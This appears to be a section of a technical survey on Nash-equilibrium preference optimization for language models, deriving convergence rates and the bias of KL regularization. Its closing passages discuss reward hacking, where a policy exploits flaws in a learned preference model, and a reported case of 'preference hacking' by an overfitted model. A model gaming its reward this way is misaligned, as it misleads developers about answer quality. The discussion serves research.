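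According to *Interaction Matters* (2018), the theorem also limits accuracy, because getting within $\varepsilon$ of a solution requires a step size of about $\varepsilon^2$. The paper proves exponential convergence with a fixed step size, but only for square matrices of full rank. If a von Neumann winner uses every response, then $A\pi^* = 0$ and $A$ does not have full rank. The exponential convergence result therefore does not cover the games in which plain self-play was shown above to drift away from the winner.

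The footnote is partly right. Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite later proofs, from 2019 and 2021, that the final policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges when the policies are probability distributions. Those proofs assume a unique equilibrium, an assumption that can fail for language models because responses have paraphrases, and the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

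## Nash mirror descent and the final policy in the regularized game

Under plain self-play, the final policy keeps circling the von Neumann winner. In the regularized game, the KL penalty makes the final policy converge to the regularized equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$, given exact updates and a suitable step size, so averaging checkpoints is unnecessary. The published theorems give very different bounds on how long this takes. For two nearly identical updates and the same target, one theorem requires 160,000 steps and another requires 177, mostly because of differences in the proofs rather than in the algorithms.

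### Why the penalty stops the cycling

With the penalty, each update first moves every log-probability a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the way towards the reference policy's (3% for $\eta = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.1$), and then adds the payoffs. This pull is strongest near the boundary, where plain self-play ends up, because a response with almost no probability has a log-probability far below the reference's.

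The pull points towards the reference, though, and the policy ends up at $\pi^*_\tau$, which is a different place. To see why, write the net cost of response $y$ as the penalty minus the margin:

$$F(\pi)_y = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - (A\pi)_y .$$

Mirror descent shifts probability from responses with a high net cost to responses with a low one. At $\pi^*_\tau$ all responses have the same net cost, so nothing moves. A game is strongly monotone if there is a constant $m > 0$ such that, for any two policies,

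$$\sum_y \big(F(\pi)_y - F(\pi')_y\big)\big(\pi(y)-\pi'(y)\big) \;\ge\; m\,\|\pi-\pi'\|_1^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. In the regularized game, the left-hand side equals

$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

The payoffs contribute nothing to the left-hand side of the strong monotonicity inequality, because $(\pi-\pi')^\top A(\pi-\pi') = 0$ for a skew-symmetric matrix $A$. Munos and colleagues use a two-player version of this identity in their uniqueness proof. Without the penalty, the left-hand side is therefore always zero. With it, the left-hand side is $\tau$ times the sum of the KL divergences between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in both directions. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least half the squared $\|\cdot\|_1$ distance, so the regularized game is strongly monotone with $m = \tau$.

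If the steps are very small and $\pi' = \pi^*_\tau$, this quantity is the rate at which $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi)$ falls during training. In plain self-play the rate is zero, so the policy moves in closed loops. With the penalty, the rate is at least $\tau$ times the current divergence, so the divergence decays exponentially.

Steps of finite size still overshoot, as they do without a penalty. But the pull is proportional to $\eta$ and the overshoot to $\eta^2$, so the pull is larger than the overshoot when the step size is small enough. In the running example, with $\tau = 0.1$ and the reference $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, the equilibrium is about $(0.275, 0.280, 0.445)$. Linearizing around that point shows that it attracts nearby policies for step sizes up to about 3.9 and repels them above that.

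Liu and colleagues simulated this game with $\eta = 0.3$ and the same penalty, and the policy settled at a point other than the von Neumann winner. The regularized equilibrium has a duality gap of 0.059 here.

### One step of Nash-MD

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, starts from the same blend of current policy and reference as ordinary mirror descent:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

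This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The algorithm then measures each response's margin against the mixture and updates from the mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\tilde\pi_t)_y\big).$$

Ordinary mirror descent measures the margins against the current policy $\pi_t$ instead. The two algorithms differ in nothing else.

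The table follows one Nash-MD step from the uniform policy in the running example, with $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

| Response | Current policy | Mixture | Margin against mixture | Factor | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.333 | 0.319 | −0.040 | 0.961 | 0.306 |
| b | 0.333 | 0.349 | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
| c | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.044 | 1.045 | 0.347 |

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi)$ falls from 0.0270 to 0.0215. Ordinary mirror descent would have produced $(0.308, 0.349, 0.343)$ from the same start.

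Nash-MD needs only two models, the current one and the reference, but sampling from their mixture is hard because its normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token distributions one token at a time. This produces a somewhat different distribution over whole responses, which the theorem does not cover.

### The proof and its two consequences

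The central result is a bound on a single step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + 2\eta^2 .$$

The first part of the proof deals with the blending. Let $S_t$ be the mixture's normalizing constant. Taking logarithms of the mixture gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tilde\pi_t) = (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) + \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log S_t .$$

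Setting $\pi = \tilde\pi_t$ makes the left-hand side zero. Since divergences are never negative, it follows that $\log S_t \le -\eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

The payoff step works as it did for plain self-play, except that it starts from the mixture:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\tilde\pi_t) - \eta\,\pi_\tau^{*\top} A\tilde\pi_t + \log Z_t ,$$

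where $Z_t$ is the average of $e^{\eta m}$ over the margins $m$ of responses drawn from the mixture. Now set $\pi = \pi^*_\tau$ in the blending formula and substitute it. The margin and the two divergences from the reference combine into a regularized payoff:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) - \eta\,J_\tau(\pi^*_\tau,\tilde\pi_t) + \log Z_t .$$

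The equilibrium policy never has a negative regularized payoff against any opponent, so the middle term can only improve the bound. This step depends on playing against the mixture, because the blending step produces exactly the penalty that the mixture would incur as an opponent. With $\pi_t$ as the opponent, the terms would not match.

The remaining term is $\log Z_t$. The margins average to zero under the mixture, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds it by $\eta^2/8$. This is 16 times smaller than $2\eta^2$, the error term in the general lemma that Munos and colleagues use.

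The first consequence concerns shrinking steps. Take $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$ and suppose the divergence after $t$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(t+1))$. The one-step bound then gives

$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{t+2}\Big)\frac{8}{\tau^2(t+1)} + \frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)^2} \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)} ,$$

so by induction

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)} .$$

The starting policy does not appear in the bound because the first step has $\eta\tau = 1$, which replaces that policy with the reference. The same induction with Hoeffding's constant gives $1/(2\tau^2(T+1))$.

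With a constant step size, the errors add up to a geometric series:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \le (1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0) + \frac{2\eta}{\tau} .$$

The first term decays exponentially, but more training doesn't reduce the second. For $\tau = 0.1$, reducing the second term to 0.0025 requires a step size of 0.000125, which makes the exponential decay very slow.

Is the floor real, or only a weakness of the proof? Substituting one Nash-MD update into the next mixture gives

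$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta(1-\eta\tau)(A\tilde\pi_t)_y\big).$$

This is ordinary mirror descent with step size $\eta(1-\eta\tau)$ and a slightly larger penalty, $\tau/(1-\eta\tau)$. The mixtures therefore approach the equilibrium of a slightly different game, and the policies settle a little away from $\pi^*_\tau$. Their divergence from $\pi^*_\tau$ does not fall to zero, but it levels off far below the floor in the theorem's bound. In the running example with $\eta = 1$, Nash-MD converges to about $(0.271, 0.264, 0.464)$, where the divergence is 0.0009, compared with the theorem's floor of 20.

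### Playing against the current policy

Several methods use ordinary mirror descent instead. The regularized equilibrium is the minimizer of the Online IPO objective (Calandriello et al., 2024). But Online IPO trains by policy gradient, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) that it is unclear how well this minimizes the objective.

Zhang and colleagues replace it with a sequence of regression problems, in a method they call INPO. In each round the current policy generates pairs of responses and the judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The new policy minimizes the average of

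$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2 .$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the unique minimizer is the exact mirror descent step. The normalizing constant cancels, as in Direct Nash Optimization, but INPO does not have to estimate any response's win rate. (Zhang and colleagues write $\eta$ for the inverse of the step size, so their formulas look different.)

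Their theorem for the final policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \le \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2(T+1)}, \qquad C = \max(B\tau, 1),$$

with the same shrinking steps as Nash-MD. It assumes that $|\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))| \le B$ for every response and every policy in the run. The proof needs this bound because it counts the penalty $\tau\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as part of the payoff, and a payoff without a limit could produce a step of any size.

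For exact updates that start from the reference, the assumption always holds. Apart from normalization, $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is a weighted average of past margins divided by $\tau$. Margins lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so after normalization the log-ratio is at most $1/\tau$ in absolute value. We can therefore take $B = 1/\tau$, which gives $C = 1$ and makes INPO's bound only four times Nash-MD's. When a neural network fits each step only approximately, the log-ratio has no such automatic limit, so the assumption is a real restriction.

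Munos and colleagues note that MTPO, a 2024 method for multi-turn conversations, uses the same update, but that the convergence rate in its theorem depends on the inverse of the smallest probability in the reference policy. This inverse is enormous for long responses. They present the absence of this dependence as an advantage of Nash-MD, but the same calculation shows that ordinary mirror descent doesn't need the dependence either.

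For the average policy, Zhang and colleagues bound the regularized duality gap by a constant times $C\sqrt{D/T}$, where $D$ is the largest divergence of any allowed policy from the reference. As with plain self-play, the rarest response determines $D$. The penalty allows a better constant, though, because an opponent's best reply in the regularized game diverges from the reference by at most $1/\tau$. Beyond that, the penalty would outweigh any possible gain in win rate. With the step size adjusted to match, $1/\tau$ can replace $D$.

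### The linear rate

All these final-policy bounds shrink like $1/T$. Liu and colleagues prove something much stronger for ordinary mirror descent with a constant step size. If $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2+0.5)$ and training starts from the reference, then after $k$ updates

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_k) \le \Big(1-\frac{\eta\tau}{2}\Big)^{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) .$$

This rate is linear, meaning every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining divergence, so the divergence converges to zero. This is possible because $\pi^*_\tau$ is a fixed point of ordinary mirror descent at any step size.

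Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, double the exponent and allow larger steps. Their proof shows where the speed comes from. Let $M = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)$ be the distance the policy moves in a step and $R = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi^*_\tau)$. One step of mirror descent satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) = (1-\eta\tau)\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) - M\big] - \eta\tau R + \eta\,(\pi_{t+1}-\pi^*_\tau)^\top A(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1}) .$$

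Only the last term can push the policy away. It is there because the update uses payoffs against $\pi_t$ when the policy is already on its way to $\pi_{t+1}$. No entry of $A$ exceeds 1/2 in size, so Pinsker's inequality limits the term to $\eta\sqrt{RM}$, which is at most $\eta\tau R + \eta M/(4\tau)$. The $R$ terms cancel. If $\eta \le 4\tau/(1+4\tau^2)$, the negative $M$ term also covers what is left, and

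$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) .$$

At the largest allowed step size, each update divides the divergence by at least $1+4\tau^2$.

The policy moves less and less as it approaches equilibrium, so the overshoot disappears even with a fixed step size. The $1/T$ proofs do not use this fact. They bound the error at every step by the same amount, of order $\eta^2$, however close the policy is to equilibrium. Removing that error from the bound requires shrinking the steps, which also slows progress.

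The two linear rates differ for a smaller reason. Liu and colleagues drop $R$ and use half of the pull to absorb the overshoot, which leaves $\eta\tau/2$. (Their proof also loses a factor of 2 in Pinsker's inequality, but it overestimates the payoffs' sensitivity by the same factor, so the theorem still holds.) Their simulation uses $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, which is above their theorem's limit of 0.196 for $\eta$ but below the limit of 0.385 that Nan and colleagues prove.

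If the penalty is strong enough, the update converges even without the KL distance from the current policy. Each new policy is then the regularized best reply to the previous one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that this update converges geometrically when preferences are weak relative to the penalty. In the running example, a linear approximation suggests that it converges for $\tau$ above about 0.2. At $\tau = 0.1$, the best replies overshoot and the policy moves away from the equilibrium.

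### From divergence to duality gap

A small divergence from $\pi^*_\tau$ is useful only if it implies something about win rates. When the policy changes from $\pi^*_\tau$ to $\pi$, the margin of any response against it changes by at most $\tfrac12\|\pi-\pi^*_\tau\|_1$. The duality gap is twice the largest margin, so with Pinsker's inequality

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(\pi^*_\tau) + \|\pi-\pi^*_\tau\|_1 \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(\pi^*_\tau) + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi)} .$$

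The first term comes from the penalty and does not depend on training. The second bounds the excess due to stopping early, and it may be far too large. For the uniform policy in the running example, it is 0.23, while the actual excess is 0.008. Moving away from $\pi^*_\tau$ can even reduce the gap, as moving to the von Neumann winner does.

Keeping the excess to at most 0.1 requires a divergence of at most 0.005. With $\tau = 0.1$, Nash-MD's theorem guarantees such a divergence once $8/(0.01\,(T+1)) \le 0.005$, which takes about 160,000 steps.

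The linear rates also require an upper bound on the starting divergence. At equilibrium, switching from $\pi^*_\tau$ to the reference gains nothing, so $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is at most the margin of $\pi^*_\tau$ over the reference, which is at most 1/2. The starting divergence is therefore at most $1/(2\tau)$, or 5 for $\tau = 0.1$. Under the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the largest allowed step size is 0.196, and each update removes 0.98% of the divergence. Reducing the divergence from 5 to 0.005 takes 702 updates.

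| Guarantee for the final policy | τ = 0.1, excess 0.1 | τ = 0.1, excess 0.01 | τ = 0.01, excess 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Zhang and colleagues, with B = 1/τ | 640,000 | 64 million | 64 million |
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | 160,000 | 16 million | 16 million |
| Nash-MD with Hoeffding's constant | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Mirror descent, Liu and colleagues | 702 | 1,169 | 92,000 |
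| Mirror descent, Nan and colleagues | 177 | 294 | 23,000 |

The first and fourth rows describe the same exact update with different step sizes. Tightening the target from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the $1/T$ counts by 100 but less than doubles the linear ones. Weakening the penalty raises every count at least in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. None of the counts depends on the number of possible responses, unlike the bounds for plain self-play.

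Even the linear bounds are loose. In the running example, the starting divergence is only 0.10, and Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of 306 updates, but a linear approximation near the equilibrium suggests that about 80 would be enough.

The regularized gap needs slightly more information. A similar calculation gives

$$\mathrm{gap}_\tau(\pi) \le 2\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\tau) + \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi),$$

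which involves the divergence in both directions. The theorems above bound only the second one. Close to the equilibrium the two are nearly equal, and the regularized gap then shrinks in proportion to the divergence instead of its square root.

Language-model training uses step sizes far above the range where the linear rates hold. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran INPO for three rounds with a step size of 200 and $\tau \approx 0.0017$. For that penalty, Nan and colleagues' theorem requires a step size of at most 0.0067, which is about 30,000 times smaller. Some limit is necessary, because in the running example with the same penalty, the equilibrium repels nearby policies at any step size above about 0.08. The $1/T$ theorem allows large early steps, and its schedule reaches a step size of 200 at the fifth update, but after three rounds its bound on the divergence is still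 in the millions.

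## How far the regularized equilibrium lies from the von Neumann winner

With exact updates and a suitable step size, mirror descent brings the final policy arbitrarily close to the regularized equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$. But $\pi^*_\tau$ is generally not a von Neumann winner, and more training cannot change that. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, response $c$ beats $\pi^*_\tau$ 52.9% of the time, which corresponds to the duality gap of 0.059 found earlier. This gap is the bias of the penalty. It is at most proportional to $\tau$, but for a language model the constant of proportionality can be very large, and a smaller $\tau$ makes training much slower. Researchers disagree about whether the bias is an error.

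### Bounding the bias

Write $m_y = (A\pi^*_\tau)_y$ for the margin by which response $y$ beats the regularized equilibrium. The equilibrium condition is $\pi^*_\tau(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{m_y/\tau}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$m_y = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*_\tau(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \tau\log Z .$$

Now average both sides over responses drawn from $\pi^*_\tau$. The left-hand side becomes zero, because a policy ties with itself. The first term on the right becomes $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. So $\log Z$ is minus that divergence, and

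$$m_y = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi^*_\tau(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right] \;\le\; \tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds one and no divergence is negative. The gap is twice the largest margin, so

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi^*_\tau) \;\le\; 2\tau\max_y\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} ,$$

which is $2\tau\log n$ for a uniform reference over $n$ responses. Zhou and colleagues reach the uniform case by another route. A policy's divergence from the uniform distribution lies between 0 and $\log n$, so the penalized payoff never differs from the plain one by more than $\tau\log n$, and the gap contains two such payoffs. Their argument works for every policy, not only the equilibrium: the plain gap is at most the regularized gap plus $2\tau\log n$.

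An opponent may also mix responses. Averaging the formula for $m_y$ over a rival policy $\pi'$ gives

$$\pi'^\top A\,\pi^*_\tau = \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi^*_\tau) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \;\le\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) .$$

A rival can therefore beat $\pi^*_\tau$ only by moving away from the reference, and its win rate exceeds 50% by at most $\tau$ times its divergence from the reference. With $\tau = 0.1$, a rival with a divergence of 0.2 wins at most 52% of the time. The reference has zero divergence, so it cannot beat $\pi^*_\tau$. In the running example, it loses 52.1% of the time.

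The exact formula also shows when the bias is zero. The largest margin is zero only if the largest log-ratio $\log(\pi^*_\tau(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ equals its average under $\pi^*_\tau$, which requires all the log-ratios to be equal and the two policies to be identical. So the bias is zero exactly when the reference is already a von Neumann winner among the responses it can produce. For example, three equally large groups of raters can produce a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. A uniform reference breaks even against every response in this cycle, so it is the regularized equilibrium for every $\tau$ and its gap is zero, although the bound allows a gap of 0.22 at $\tau = 0.1$.

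### A game with two responses

The size of the bias is easiest to see with two responses, where $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time. Always answering $a$ is the von Neumann winner. Against a policy $\pi$, the margin of $a$ is $0.1\,\pi(b)$ and the margin of $b$ is $-0.1\,\pi(a)$. The two margins differ by 0.1 whatever the policy, so the equilibrium condition has a closed-form solution:

$$\pi^*_\tau(a) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{0.1}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(\pi^*_\tau) = 0.2\,\pi^*_\tau(b),$$

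where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium answers $a$ 73% of the time and has a gap of 0.054, against a bound of 0.139.

Suppose that the reference almost never answers $a$, and the logarithm of the probability ratio is −10. At $\tau = 0.1$ the penalized payoff raises it by only 1, to −9. The equilibrium then answers $a$ about once in 8,000 attempts, and its gap is almost 0.2, the largest possible in this game.

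The table shows how the gap changes as the penalty weakens, with the bound in brackets. The last column is for the running example with reference $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$.

| τ | Two responses, uniform reference | Two responses, log ratio −10 | Cycle of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 (0.139) | 0.200 (2.0) | 0.059 (0.32) |
| 0.01 | 0.000009 (0.014) | 0.100 (0.20) | 0.0091 (0.032) |
| 0.005 | below 0.000000001 (0.007) | 0.000009 (0.10) | 0.0047 (0.016) |

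When one response beats all the others, the bias disappears exponentially fast as $\tau$ shrinks, but only once $\tau$ is small enough for the margin to outweigh the higher probability that the reference policy gives the worse response. For the second column, this starts at $\tau = 0.01$.

In the cycle, the bias falls only in proportion to $\tau$. The winner $\pi^*$ uses all three responses there, and $\pi^*_\tau$ approaches it as $\tau$ goes to zero, so the exact formula gives

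$$\frac{\mathrm{gap}(\pi^*_\tau)}{\tau} \;\to\; 2\left[\max_y\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right] \approx 0.95 .$$

The games that motivate Nash methods are therefore also the ones where a small penalty leaves the most persistent bias.

The dependence on $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ is needed, and no general bound of this form could be much tighter. In the two-response game with a log ratio of −100 and $\tau = 0.1/95$, the gap is 0.199 and the bound is 0.211.

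### What the bound says about long responses

A log ratio of −100 is ordinary for text. The 200-token response from the self-play calculation, at about 37% per token, has a reference probability of $e^{-200}$. For $\tau = 0.1$, the bound on the gap is then 40, which is uninformative because no gap exceeds 1. At this penalty, the bound is informative only for responses with a reference probability above 0.67%.

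Experiments with language models use weaker penalties. Munos and colleagues trained their summarization models with $\tau = 0.008$, for which the bound is still 3.2. INPO's main experiments used $\tau \approx 0.0017$, which lowers the bound to 0.68, so a rival response of this kind could win up to 84% of its comparisons. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 against such rivals requires $\tau = 0.00025$. Less likely responses require an even smaller $\tau$. Most of them are gibberish that would lose every comparison, but they cannot be ruled out without assumptions about the judge.

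Looking at one string at a time exaggerates the problem, though. Let $G$ be a group of rewordings that the judge treats alike, and consider a rival that samples from the reference but keeps only answers in $G$. Its divergence from the reference is $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G))$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G)$ is the total probability of the group. The bound for mixed rivals then says that each answer in $G$ beats $\pi^*_\tau$ by a margin of at most

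$$\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G)} .$$

If the rewordings have somewhat different win rates, the bound holds for their average.

If 1% of the reference's answers to a prompt take a certain approach, then at $\tau = 0.008$ answers of that kind beat the regularized equilibrium at most 53.7% of the time on average, however long they are. If only one answer in a million takes the approach, the limit rises to 61%. So at realistic penalties the bias can be modest for kinds of answer that the reference gives occasionally, and large for kinds it almost never gives. These limits apply to the equilibrium itself, which a real training run may not reach.

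### The price of a smaller penalty

Shrinking $\tau$ reduces the bias. To get a final policy with a plain gap of at most $\varepsilon$ when the reference is uniform, Zhou and colleagues choose $\tau = \varepsilon/(4\log n)$, which limits the bias to $\varepsilon/2$. Stopping early adds at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T)}$ to the gap, so the divergence has to fall to $\varepsilon^2/8$ to keep this bound within the remaining $\varepsilon/2$.

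Nash-MD's theorem bounds the divergence by $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^2/8$ and inserting $\tau$ gives

$$T + 1 = \frac{64}{\tau^2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1024\,(\log n)^2}{\varepsilon^4} .$$

For ordinary mirror descent, Nan and colleagues' theorem divides the divergence by at least $1+4\tau^2$ in each update, at the largest step size it allows. Training starts at the uniform reference, where the divergence is at most $\log n$. The number of updates is therefore

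$$T = \frac{\log(8\log n/\varepsilon^2)}{\log(1+4\tau^2)} \;\approx\; \frac{4\,(\log n)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8\log n}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

We derive both counts here by combining the published theorems with the bias bound. The theorems concern only the distance to $\pi^*_\tau$. Zhou and colleagues call it unclear whether Nash-MD approaches an equilibrium of the plain game, because Munos and colleagues bound the KL divergence in only one direction. But the bound on early stopping used above needs only that direction, and the other direction matters only for the regularized gap.

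| Guarantee of a plain gap of at most ε, n = 1,000 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy, plain self-play | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Final policy, mirror descent with τ = ε/(4 log n) | 164,000 | 25 million |
| Final policy, Nash-MD with τ = ε/(4 log n) | 490 million | 4.9 trillion |

The regularized game gives a guarantee for a single deployable policy, but guaranteeing a duality gap of 0.1 takes over 100 times as many updates as plain self-play needs to guarantee the same gap for its average policy. For 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of mirror descent updates rises to about 30 billion.

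Some of this is avoidable. Hoeffding's constant makes the Nash-MD counts 16 times smaller. For mirror descent, splitting $\varepsilon$ evenly is wasteful, since extra accuracy costs only a logarithm while a smaller $\tau$ costs its inverse square. Giving 90% of $\varepsilon$ to the bias reduces 164,000 updates to about 70,000. (For Nash-MD the even split is already the best one.)

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) also note in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) that a stronger penalty makes the algorithm converge faster, but to a point further from the original equilibrium. They quote a 2022 theorem by Sokota and colleagues on magnetic mirror descent, an update that includes the reference penalty directly. The theorem's convergence rate depends on a constant measuring how sensitive the payoffs are to a change of policy. In a preference game that constant is 1/2, and at the largest allowed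 step size the theorem gives a factor of $1+4\tau^2$ per update, the same as in Nan and colleagues' theorem.

Each step removes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the divergence, and the step size $\eta$ must shrink in proportion to $\tau$ to prevent overshooting. The fraction is therefore of order $\tau^2$, and the number of steps needed is of order $1/\tau^2$. Extragradient updates don't require the step size to shrink with $\tau$, so they need fewer steps when $\tau$ is small. Another way to remove the bias from regularization is to keep $\tau$ fixed and update the reference policy.

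### Is the bias an error?

In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues use the term "robust alignment" for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, and they list Nash-MD and INPO as methods that lack it. They describe the regularization penalty as a way to keep training stable. Wang and colleagues go further and say that the regularized equilibrium fails to reflect people's true preferences.

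Liu and colleagues' claim is mathematically correct for every $\tau > 0$ unless the reference is already a von Neumann winner. But it doesn't quantify the loss, because a policy lacks robust alignment whether it loses 50.1% or 90% of its comparisons with one rare response. The claim that the equilibrium misrepresents true preferences also depends on the premise that the matrix $A$ in the game is people's preferences. In many training runs, $A$ comes from a learned model, and the von Neumann winner is robust only with respect to the preferences the model predicts.

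Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be less accurate far from the reference, a reason Ye and colleagues also give, and developers may need to stay close to a policy they know to be safe.

The first reason for the penalty is strongest when the errors in the learned matrix are concentrated on responses far from the reference. If every entry is within $\delta$ of the truth, the von Neumann winner of the learned game has a true gap of at most $2\delta$, even without a penalty. Munos and colleagues argue that with unlimited data and a perfect model class, a preference model does not depend on which policy produced its training data, but that with limited data, its accuracy depends on how much data lies nearby.

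In the version of the two-response game with a log ratio of −10, the learned model predicts that the rare answer $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time. If the model is right, the penalty at $\tau = 0.1$ is harmful because it leaves a gap of almost 0.2 that an unpenalized method would have removed. But if $a$ is a string that only exploits an error in the model, and people prefer $b$ 90% of the time, the penalty helps. The unpenalized winner always answers $a$ and has a true gap of 0.8, whereas the regularized equilibrium almost always answers $b$ and has a true gap of about 0.0001. If these are the only two possibilities, the penalty reduces the expected gap when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds one in five.

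The algorithm receives the same matrix and the same reference in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The KL penalty measures how unusual an answer is, which is at best a proxy for how unreliable the judge is about it. The penalty therefore suppresses a rare good answer as much as a rare exploit with the same measured win rate.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeat this defense in stronger terms. They say that maximizing an observed preference without a penalty often leads to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure instead of improving the answers), less varied output and hallucinated text. They take the regularized game as the target and measure success only by penalized payoffs.

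They also prove a bound that favors regularization. Suppose a learner estimates the preferences and plays the regularized equilibrium of the estimated game. In their model of preferences, the regularized gap of this policy is at most proportional to the *square* of the estimation error, whereas without a penalty their argument gives only a linear bound. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, including KL. But the constant grows like $1/\tau$, so the advantage fades as the penalty weakens, and the regularized gap excludes the bias that the penalty introduces. The theorem makes a good case that the regularized game is easier to learn from data, but it doesn't show that its equilibrium is the policy people should want.

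Munos and colleagues report a possible example of hacking. They trained one model solely to beat the fixed reference policy. A separate and much larger judge, PaLM 2 Large, preferred this model to the reference 94% of the time, but the model lost to every other trained model and lost 85% of its comparisons with the RLHF baseline. They suggest that it overfitted to its particular opponent and call this "preference hacking". This is weak evidence for the penalty, however, because the Nash models that beat it were trained with the same $\tau = 0.008$ but against different opponents.

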